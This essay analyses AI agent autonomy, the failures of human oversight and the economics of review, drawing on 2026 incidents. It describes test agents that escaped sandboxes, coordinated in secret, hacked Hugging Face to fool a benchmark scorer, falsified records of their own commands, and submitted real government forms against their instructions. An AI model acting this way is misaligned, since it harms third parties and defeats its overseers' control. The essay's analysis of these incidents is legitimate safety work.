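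They reply to two opposing views. They tell people who draw no distinction between levels of agent that this has caused confusion, and that naming the top level lets everyone see which systems are the problem. The other view is that full autonomy would help researchers understand human intelligence, or that artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous by nature and bring large economic gains. They answer that if anyone builds such a system, humans should keep some control over it. That repeats their conclusion without showing that a controlled system would bring the same gains.

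Elsewhere they argue that AI agents are not known to have beliefs or desires, so agency itself has no value to weigh against the risks. This answers people who think autonomy is good for the agent, but it doesn't address the more common view that autonomy is good because of what the agent produces.

### Twelve more arguments, and six against

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi and colleagues offer twelve arguments. They reject any time limit on their position because some of the arguments would hold however far the technology advances. Only about a third of the twelve specifically concern full autonomy.

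| Argument | The worry | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Existential threat | A system swaps its assigned goal for one that endangers humanity | Full autonomy |
| Side-stepping control | Systems try to disable oversight | Full autonomy |
| Selfish coordination | An agent takes resources, such as energy, for its own ends | Full autonomy |
| Ethical dilemmas | People disagree about which goals a system should choose | Full autonomy |
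| Inherited attributes | Models learn deception and prejudice from human data | AI in general |
| Bias | Systems reproduce inequalities of race, gender and class | AI in general |
| Reward hacking | Training rewards a high score, however the system gets it | AI in general |
| Covert reasoning | A model's written reasoning can omit part of its actual reasoning | AI in general |
| Security | Attackers plant hidden behaviour in training data | AI in general |
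| Job losses | Machines replace workers | AI in general |
| Blind trust | Users accept outputs without checking them | AI in general |
| New risks | Reported incidents have risen sharply | AI in general |

The general arguments still have some force, since full autonomy removes the person who might notice the bias or the hidden behaviour. But a chatbot has most of these problems too. The incident figures, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, began rising in February 2023, from under 100 to over 600, a few months after ChatGPT launched as a chatbot. They count media reports, which increase with use and with press interest. The 15 examples in the paper's appendix include Microsoft's Tay chatbot, a hacked vacuum cleaner and a round of layoffs, and those three are weak evidence about fully autonomous agents.

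Adewumi and colleagues also answer six counterarguments, with mixed success. To the claim that humans are a bottleneck and progress would be faster without them, they reply that people would lose their sense of contributing something. That would be a real loss, but it doesn't answer the claim about speed. Their replies on safety measures are stronger. Some researchers propose to make every AI system friendly to humanity from the start. Adewumi and colleagues reply that developers already try, and that training on human feedback has produced systems that flatter users or game their rewards. They praise company safety protocols but note that none guarantees safety. In response to the hope that agents will cooperate with people and avoid interfering with their goals, they argue that an agent that can change its own goals might stop cooperating, so somebody still has to oversee it.

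The fifth counterargument draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that being autonomous means acting on universal moral principles, so a truly autonomous machine would have to be ethical. Adewumi and colleagues respond that humans are autonomous and often behave badly. A Kantian would say that people who behave badly aren't acting autonomously in this sense, so the response doesn't refute the counterargument. Still, the counterargument offers little reassurance, because nobody knows how to check that a machine meets Kant's standard, and a machine can escape human control without meeting it.

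The last counterargument is that full autonomy is impossible because no rational system would change its own final goal. Adewumi and colleagues reply that reconsidering one's goals is a hallmark of intelligence, and they cite 2024 tests by Meinke and colleagues as evidence that models already do so. But by their own account, models in those tests tried to disable oversight after researchers had strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. That looks more like an agent protecting the goal it was given than choosing a new one, and such behavior would be dangerous even if no AI system ever set its own goal.

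## Reading the 2026 incidents as evidence about loss of control

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute took unauthorised actions against organisations that had no part in the tests. By far the largest incident was a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and is where Mitchell and colleagues worked.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

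OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It ran several of its models on a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well they could hack. Each agent had to attack a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves the attack worked. The agents ran in sandboxes without internet access, and OpenAI meant them to work separately. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. This model had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products because the test was meant to show what it could do.

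The sandboxes shared a service for installing software. Agents used it to leave each other messages and exploited its flaws to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took credentials and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some agents looked for flaws, others looked for passwords, and one sent out hundreds of assignments. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

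METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. They didn't need to steal the answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had also read the benchmark's published description, which said that a flag counts only if the agent obtained it through the intended flaw, and many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve that way. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent got its flag, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

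Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent that reported its task as broken and stopped would have done no harm, but OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up. Training probably made this worse. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around their tasks, and the training rewarded them for it.

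The agents' behaviour varied. Some wrote that the hacking was unethical and left the board, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Another wrote that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, but then treated "GO" in a fellow agent's message as authorisation. This is a good reason to require that approvers be human.

The evidence is unusually detailed but has gaps. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information. The team relied on AI tools it calls "often-unreliable" to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. In roughly 7% of them, agents had falsified part of the record of their own commands. METR saw this only on a small scale, but investigators and automated monitors both depend on those records.

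### Who noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left a first message for other agents, then reached the internet | A team at OpenAI saw signs of both late in the month |
| 4 to 8 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed testing |
| 8 to 12 July | Set up a new board, regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI kept the tests running |
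| 13 to 19 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | Hugging Face disclosed an attack from an unknown source |
| 19 to 21 July | Continued until OpenAI began ending the runs | OpenAI followed up a security alert, connected its agents to the attack and disclosed this |

OpenAI began to stop the runs about seven weeks after its first warning. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, so they fixed a broken service without asking why the agents were talking to each other. OpenAI could have ended the tests at any time, but nobody had both the evidence and the authority to do so. Perez identified the same weakness in stop buttons.

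Hugging Face did better with less information. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack and went to the police before it knew who was responsible. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that OpenAI, in its first statement, credited Hugging Face's security staff and defensive agents with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. But part of the attack may have stopped on its own, since many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July and METR doesn't know why.

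OpenAI's usual protections were not switched on at the time, and the company argues that they would have made a large difference. When it later tested the model with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current monitor, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

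These results are encouraging, but they are limited evidence. OpenAI had improved its monitoring after the attack, and an attack is easier to detect after it has been studied. A hundredfold reduction, if it applied evenly, would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers, and one agent was enough to start the main message board.

### The UN panel's three conditions

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident on 21 September. The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the press release accompanying the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that could together cause it: the system has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so.

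All three conditions were present at OpenAI. The agents pursued a passing score in ways OpenAI had not approved, they were good enough at hacking to get through its barriers, and the test gave them a shared service and no effective monitoring. The episode involved real servers at Hugging Face, but it began in a test that asked models to hack and left many of them with no legitimate way to succeed. Bengio's statement that the conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory" is therefore half right.

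The panel finds that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable agents, which may be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do. It says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was neglected. It is more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide that they did. Better safeguards might not fix this, because a capable agent could understand them and plan around them.

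The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it reviews practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power without recommending any. The panel also refuses to treat this uncertainty as a sign that agents will stay controllable, which seems right. Developers can't cite the successful shutdown as proof of safety.

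The incident shows that one sandbox failed to contain a capable model, and that a repair in early July failed almost at once. OpenAI had left most of its safeguards off, so the incident doesn't show how a full set of working safeguards would have performed. The press release's claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" is therefore too strong.

### A corporate failure?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think the UN panel blamed the wrong party. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, and that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few rules. They see a familiar failure of secure design and oversight that happened to involve agents. Calling it misalignment, in their view,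 shifts blame from the company to the model and invites technical fixes where the law should make the company pay. They add that existing liability is reason enough to act, without relying on disputed predictions of catastrophe.

Tucker and colleagues also object to how the panel reads the agents' messages. The brief says that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but then describes agents as willingly taking a risk for the group. They reply that a model's written reasoning is only text that is plausible given its training and input, and reveals no intention.

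OpenAI's own account supports much of the charge of negligence. The company set impossible tasks, left its monitors off and missed a warning in May. But the claim that the system did what OpenAI built it to do is too strong, because OpenAI also built a sandbox to contain the agents. And AI researchers often use "misaligned" to mean what Tucker and colleagues describe, a system whose training and incentives lead it to do things its developers didn't want. The caution about written reasoning is fair, and it makes METR's account of the motive less certain than its count of the messages. It doesn't affect the finding that agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, which matters to Hugging Face regardless of what happened inside the model.

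The real disagreement between the two sides is whether care would be enough. If negligence explains the incident, a competent company could test the same model safely, and the threat of paying damages would push companies to become competent. If the panel's more serious worry is correct, even a careful company could lose control of a better model. One incident at a careless test isn't enough evidence to decide between these two views. Liability would also be inadequate, as the brief itself points out, if a loss were too large for any single firm to cover.

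The wording of the news coverage caused a similar argument. Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW, has a typical headline. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that attracts clicks and obscures the important issues. The word suggests that the agents turned against OpenAI, but they were still trying to score well on the test OpenAI had set them. Moody still takes the danger seriously. His article describes how agents took over an old German-language wiki to use as another message board and impersonated its administrator, and he writes that OpenAI seems to have known about it for months before the public did.

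### Similar failures at other organisations

Poor security at OpenAI is probably not the whole explanation, because tests at Anthropic also went wrong. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). These agents didn't have to defeat a barrier to get online, because an outside supplier's test environment was misconfigured and left the internet open, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In a later assessment, Anthropic found that Claude had tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and had been willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Fortune (2026) reports that only the newest of the three models halted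 its attack once it recognised that the target was real.

That last detail is a single case, so it is only weak evidence that newer models are safer, and the next case was less reassuring. In the UK institute's tests, staff had deliberately given the agents internet access. KRDO reports that in 10 runs among 122 hacking challenges, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, mostly with Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute had not told the models to avoid the internet. It couldn't yet say to what extent the agent had thought the scenario was fictional.

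In October Anthropic disclosed failures that involved much less hacking skill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's report at length. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and used the police form there to report seeing someone who matched "the description", although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. The police filter marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. Anthropic didn't tell the police until October, and they called the delay unacceptable.

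Another case in the same disclosure sounds less dramatic but is a worse failure of control. 凤凰网's *Anthropic自曝家丑* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report, quotes Anthropic's explanation. An unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by mistake, the model went to the real form's website and submitted the form there, although Anthropic had explicitly told it not to. The New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026), also reported that agents had filled out visa applications on the State Department's website.

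The false tip exposed a gap in the instructions that a better list might have closed, but in the government form case an agent crossed a written limit. Anthropic judged the October cases less severe than the earlier ones, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), and the known consequences were small. But a vague task and an open internet connection were enough to produce the Philadelphia case, without a frontier model or many cooperating agents. Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

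### Refraining or containing

Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had decided to build a fully autonomous agent. OpenAI's agents had an assigned task and a sandbox, and staff could shut them down. Under the working definition, the agents were outside their limits for days but never quite became fully autonomous, because people could still stop them and eventually did. Undoing what the agents had done was harder, because they had copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. A ban only on building fully autonomous agents would have allowed the test.

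This shifts the case towards containment. If all three of the panel's conditions are necessary, removing any one of them prevents the harm, and in 2026 the environment was the easiest to change. OpenAI could have isolated the sandboxes from each other, turned on the monitors it already had and acted on what its staff saw in May. These measures would have been a much smaller sacrifice than giving up capable agents.

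Human approval of finished work would have done little. The invented firm's reviewers see a change only after the agent has completed all 50 steps. If the agent was given a bug report for a nonexistent fault and broke into another company's servers at step 20 to look for a way to pass its tests, the damage would be done before any reviewer saw the result. Reviewers might even find nothing wrong with the code. The firm has to rely on tight permissions and on monitoring the agent while it works to guard against this kind of failure.

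But the incidents also weaken the case for the main alternative to refraining, the semi-autonomous agents that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. OpenAI believed it was running agents within limits, but a capable agent is semi-autonomous only if the limits its developer sets hold against that particular agent. It is only partly reassuring that the safeguards were reduced in these incidents, because OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and whoever runs those can leave the safeguards off too.

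It therefore makes sense to build fully autonomous agents only where containment has been shown to work, and to keep them contained. OpenAI has partly taken this approach. In late August it was still holding off on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that had rewarded the cheating, while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The case for not building such agents at all would be much stronger if agents escaped from a well-isolated test while the monitors were running and staff were responding to the alerts.

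## Checking whether human oversight works

The advice to stop at semi-autonomous agents depends on people noticing when they need to step in. The invented firm's figures do too, since its reviewers catch 70% of harmful faults. If they caught only 10%, nine harmful faults a week would go live instead of three, and the firm would still pay for 250 hours of review.

### Why it is hard to supervise a good machine

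In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". Engineers automate the routine part of a job and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But doing the routine part is how people stay in practice and learn what normal operation looks like, so as the machine improves, its operator becomes less prepared for the rare failures that still need a human.

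Later research described automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The bias is worse when people see the suggestion before forming their own view. People who watch instead of acting also lose situation awareness, their understanding of what is happening and what it means. Approval fatigue occurs when a system asks for permission so often that people stop reading the requests.

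Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this research to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent must authorise its actions, check its claims and foresee the consequences, all while trying to finish a job. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. Over time they lose the skills needed to judge the work, and newcomers may never acquire them. Mitchell and Ghosh also co-wrote the 2025 paper against full autonomy, whose recommendation depends on the human oversight they question here.

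Mitchell and colleagues also describe a "potential" feedback loop. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents by how often users approve of the result. If a tired overseer approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training rewards confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make the next overseer less likely to look closely. A model could even learn which failures people tend to miss. This could all happen without any developer intending it. The loop is plausible because there is evidence that users prefer and trust models that agree with them, but Mitchell and colleagues don't document a case of it in an agent.

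### What people do with permission requests

Coding agents provide the most data. Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. These rates alone are weak evidence of whether oversight works, because most commands are harmless. If the invented firm's reviewers rejected only the seven harmful changes they catch each week, they would approve 98.6% of changes.

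A better test is whether people refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six that it missed, so the two checks together would have stopped 89.6%.

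The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who decided on each action approved 40.3% of those in which the agent overreached, and so stopped about 60%. That figure comes from an exploratory analysis, but it is too far from 13.6% for the two results to support a single human catch rate. In the study's initial sample of 94 people, permission policies that participants wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case decisions did.

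The approval requests themselves are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

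Many users switch approval requests off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. In an earlier Anthropic study, described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that the share rises above 40% with experience. The increase could be due to complacency, or experienced users may have learned when the agent is reliable.

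People are more critical when they are asked to approve something larger. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections were probably about taste rather than safety, but they show that users don't approve everything automatically.

### What reviewers do with finished code

The firm's reviewers have half an hour per change, so a study of people clicking through prompts doesn't refute the 70% figure. Studies of code review are closer to their situation.

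*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% from reviewers' first reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

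Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, but they had no measure of code quality, so they can't rule out that the agents improved. The drop in comments is weaker evidence than it looks, because reviewers usually have less to say about changes they approve. While 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so. We also can't tell from the study whether anyone missed more faults.

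An experiment can check whether oversight works, because the researchers know where the faults are. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent ones while feeling highly confident, sometimes because they ran only generic checks and sometimes because they misread evidence of the defect. This is a problem for the firm, because its 2% counts the faults that remain after testing, which are mostly silent.

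Interviews suggest how experienced developers end up in this position. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Few watched the agents work. When reviewing the results, they used four shortcuts: they assumed the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof the code was right, skimmed, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. But practice varied with the stakes, and another developer read and approved every line of serious software. The interviews can't show how often these shortcuts led developers to miss faults.

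The evidence is weakest for the claim that overseers lose their skills. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies and a brain-activity study of people who wrote essays with a language model, but neither group was supervising agents. There is good evidence that people tire during a session and miss silent faults. Permanent damage to their judgement is a reasonable worry, but it has not been directly tested.

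### Two opposite conclusions

Some people conclude from these findings that nominal oversight is just for show and firms should drop it. Resilient Cyber asks what happens "when we finally stop pretending". Anthropic has acted on a milder version of this view by making the automated check the default for most Claude Code users. In real sessions that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users mostly chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

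This conclusion holds only if the automated check outperforms people on real work, including on dangers its designers did not foresee, and if the person contributes nothing else of value, such as knowing what the firm wants. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approvals don't keep anyone safe. But he notes that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He also doubts that any such check could stop a malicious software package whose instructions look like an ordinary step in running the tests. Automated checks may also become less dependable, since the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which could include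 some of the changes that the invented firm's reviewers approve.

The opposite conclusion is that developers and firms should cut back autonomy until oversight works. This makes sense only if people oversee agents better when agents do less, and if the harm prevented outweighs the work forgone. The first condition fails if "less autonomy" just means more approvals. If the firm asked its reviewers to approve every step, they would face 25,000 requests a week, with 36 seconds for each, and would reach their fiftieth request after half an hour. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same point with a model in which every request uses up some of a reviewer's attention. In the model, sending the reviewer more actions eventually makes the system less safe, because routine actions leave too little attention for a dangerous one. This result does not come from a study of real reviewers. Cutting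 back autonomy would therefore have to mean giving agents less work or a narrower range of permitted actions.

There is strong evidence against asking people to approve an agent's commands one by one, but much weaker evidence against having them judge plans or finished changes. A firm can have software approve the commands and people review the plans and changes. It then becomes more important that a person can still halt the agent and undo its work.

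### Repairing oversight

Mitchell and colleagues would keep human oversight, but they want developers and the firms that use agents to design for the overseer's attention as carefully as for the agent's abilities. Four of their proposals would make the biggest difference at the invented firm.

| Repair | At the firm | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Software inserts known faults into some changes and removes them before deployment | Reviewers may learn to recognise them |
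| Batch review | Reviewers see related changes together, as one unit of work | Harm done while the agent is working has already happened |
| Rotation | Reviewers alternate between checking the agent's code and writing their own | Fewer hours are left for review |
| Separating overseer from beneficiary | The engineer waiting for a repair can't approve it | The approver may know less about the code |

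Planted errors are the most useful of the four because they replace the assumed 70% with a measurement. Airports similarly test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. If the firm planted ten errors a week, it would have 40 results after four weeks. If the true catch rate were 70%, the measured rate would fall between about 56% and 84% in most months. That is precise enough to tell 70% from 30%, though not to detect a small decline.

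Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers could use the data to judge staff, and that people may focus on scoring well instead of on what the measure is meant to achieve. They also suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, and that firms avoid output targets that reward quick approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests that agents could make approval requests more informative by previewing which files an action will touch and how it will change them.

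Most of these measures take time that the firm doesn't have. If breaks, rotation and unaided practice took a tenth of its reviewers' hours, they could check 432 changes a week instead of 480, and the backlog would grow by 68 a week. The firm would have to hire more reviewers, slow the agent down or let some low-risk changes through without review. Most developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* found supervision demanding even when agents had reduced their workload, and the study advises managers to count supervision as work.

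Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, whereas an agent asks people to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The first point is convincing, but the second is a forecast, and some users may already be adapting by closely checking only the agents' plans.

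Another objection is that better explanations and logs will fix the problems with human oversight. Supporters of checking oversight partly agree, but they point out that explanations can be wrong and that a persuasive one can increase misplaced trust. They add that better tools don't shorten reviewers' shifts, and that a tired reviewer won't read a better explanation either.

The last objection is that well-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such models, and that training on human approval can't be trusted to produce them if the people approving have stopped paying attention. This answers the claim about alignment well, but not the harder challenge from Anthropic's experiment, in which separate software did the overseer's job better than people did. Their proposed repairs include automated checks, but only as a supplement to human review.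 They also don't test the repairs together on people supervising agents, so it isn't yet known whether repaired human review would match the software.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, watch for anomalies, and override or reverse what it does. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, which is the hardest requirement to meet. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who missed silent faults often felt sure of their judgement, so a warning in a training course probably won't be enough.

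These duties do not apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers have delayed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, many agents will fall outside the rules. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that maintains an ordinary shopping website would probably not qualify. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems built to run largely without people.

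### Signs that oversight has become nominal

A firm can't wait for an accident to find out. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents outpacing their reviewers, and warns that it can set in long before any failure is visible. Several earlier signs are available, most of them from Mitchell and colleagues and Yu and colleagues:

- Reviewers miss planted errors. This is the most direct sign.
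- Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or a complicated change takes no longer to review than a simple one.
- Reviewers disagree with the agent less as a session goes on, or as its work gets harder.
- Nobody asks for more information when the stakes rise.
- One reviewer approves a long unbroken run of changes.
- Staff have turned off permission requests, or have written rules so broad that the agent rarely needs to ask.
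- The agent produces more than the reviewers have time to check, and yet no backlog forms.

The last sign already applies to the invented firm. Its reviewers don't have time to check all 500 changes properly, so if every change goes out on schedule, some reviews are shorter than the firm believes. The firm should also expect about seven rejections a week for harmful faults. If that number fell to two, the agent might have improved or the reviewers might have become less careful, and the firm could tell which from the catch rate on planted errors.

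## Weighing the economic value of removing human review

The strongest economic case for full autonomy starts from the fact that human review is slow, even when reviewers catch every planted error. Agents become faster and cheaper every few months, but people read code about as fast as they did ten years ago. Once an agent produces more than its reviewers can check, the firm gains nothing from a faster agent unless it hires more reviewers or checks less. On this view, requiring a person to approve everything wastes most of what agents could do.

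### How review limits the gain

Suppose reviewing an agent's work on a job takes a share h of the time a person would need to do the job by hand. Even if the agent is free and instant, a person can complete at most 1/h times as many jobs as before. If review takes one eighth of the original time, the gain can't exceed eightfold. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, under which the part of a process that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole can get.

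At the invented firm, a review takes half an hour. If an engineer would have needed four hours to write the change, h is one eighth. Writing 500 changes a week by hand would take 2,000 hours, the work of 50 engineers, while reviewing them would take 250 hours.

Without review, the gain would still be limited because someone has to tell the agent what to do. If that takes six minutes per change, the gain is 6.7-fold with review and 40-fold without it.

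For a fixed amount of work, removing review also saves less than these multiples suggest. At $100 an hour, writing the 500 changes by hand would cost $200,000 a week. With the agent and full review, the firm pays people $25,000, so it already saves seven eighths of the labour cost, before the cost of running the agent. Removing review would save the last eighth. The cap matters much more if the firm could use 5,000 changes a week, which would need 2,500 hours of review. The economic case for autonomy therefore depends on whether firms would want much more work done if it were cheaper.

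### When review pays for itself

The firm spends $25,000 a week to stop seven harmful faults, or $3,571 for each. Review pays for itself if an average fault would have cost more than that. In general, the break-even point is the cost of one review divided by the product of the fault rate and the catch rate, here $50 / (0.02 × 0.7).

| Changes with a harmful fault | Break-even if reviewers catch 70% | Break-even if reviewers catch 10% |
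|---|---|---|
| 2% | $3,571 | $25,000 |
| 0.2% | $35,714 | $250,000 |

Review becomes harder to justify when reviewers are inattentive, and also when the agent improves. If the agent made a tenth as many mistakes, reviewers would read 500 changes a week to stop fewer than one fault. At some point, a careful firm could reasonably decide that the reviewers' time was better spent on other work.

Rare disasters can make review worth its cost. Suppose most faults cost a few hundred dollars but one in 1,000 costs $10 million. The rare faults add $10,000 to the average cost of a fault, so review costing $25,000 a week prevents about $70,000 in expected weekly losses.

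The firm might not discover this for a long time. Without review, ten faults a week would go live and a disaster would happen about once every two years. There is a 59% chance that the first year would pass without a disaster, and the managers who removed review could then point to $1.3 million in savings and no harm.

If one fault in 10,000 were disastrous instead, it would add only $1,000 to the average, and review probably wouldn't pay. The firm can't use its own records to tell which case applies, because at ten faults a week it would need 19 years to see 10,000 of them. It has to look at other firms' accidents and consider how much damage its agent could do by deploying the worst possible change.

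### Why firms stop reviewing too early

The break-even figure covers all the harm from a fault, but a firm that looks only at its own accounts leaves out harm to other people. Suppose an average fault costs $6,000, of which the firm bears $2,000 and its customers bear the rest. Review then prevents $42,000 of harm a week but saves the firm only $14,000. If the firm removed review, it would gain $11,000 a week, but the firm and its customers together would be $17,000 a week worse off.

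The firm would also end full review too early as its agent improved. If it counted only its own losses, it would drop review once the share of faulty changes fell below about 3.6%, so at the present 2% it would already have done so. But full review prevents enough total harm to be worthwhile until the share falls below about 1.2%.

Disasters widen the gap between a firm's losses and society's because a firm can't lose more than it has. If one fault in 1,000 causes a $10 million disaster, these disasters add $10,000 to the average loss per fault, but a firm worth $2 million bears only $2,000 of that. Liability and insurance can return some of the cost to the firm, while competition pushes it to cut review sooner. A firm may also review more than is worthwhile if customers benefit from faster repairs but it can't charge for them.

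### Projects that went past the cap

Several software projects in 2026 produced far more code than their engineers could have read. The most striking is the rewrite of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using up to 64 copies of Claude at once to translate 535,496 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. The model usage cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. (He works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.)

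The finished change added just over a million lines. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, one person would have needed about a year to read it, which would have limited the gain to threefold. Instead, at least two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and they were told to assume it was wrong. Bun also had a test suite with more than a million checks that worked on both the old and new versions. Sumner merged the new code only after it passed every test on all six platforms.

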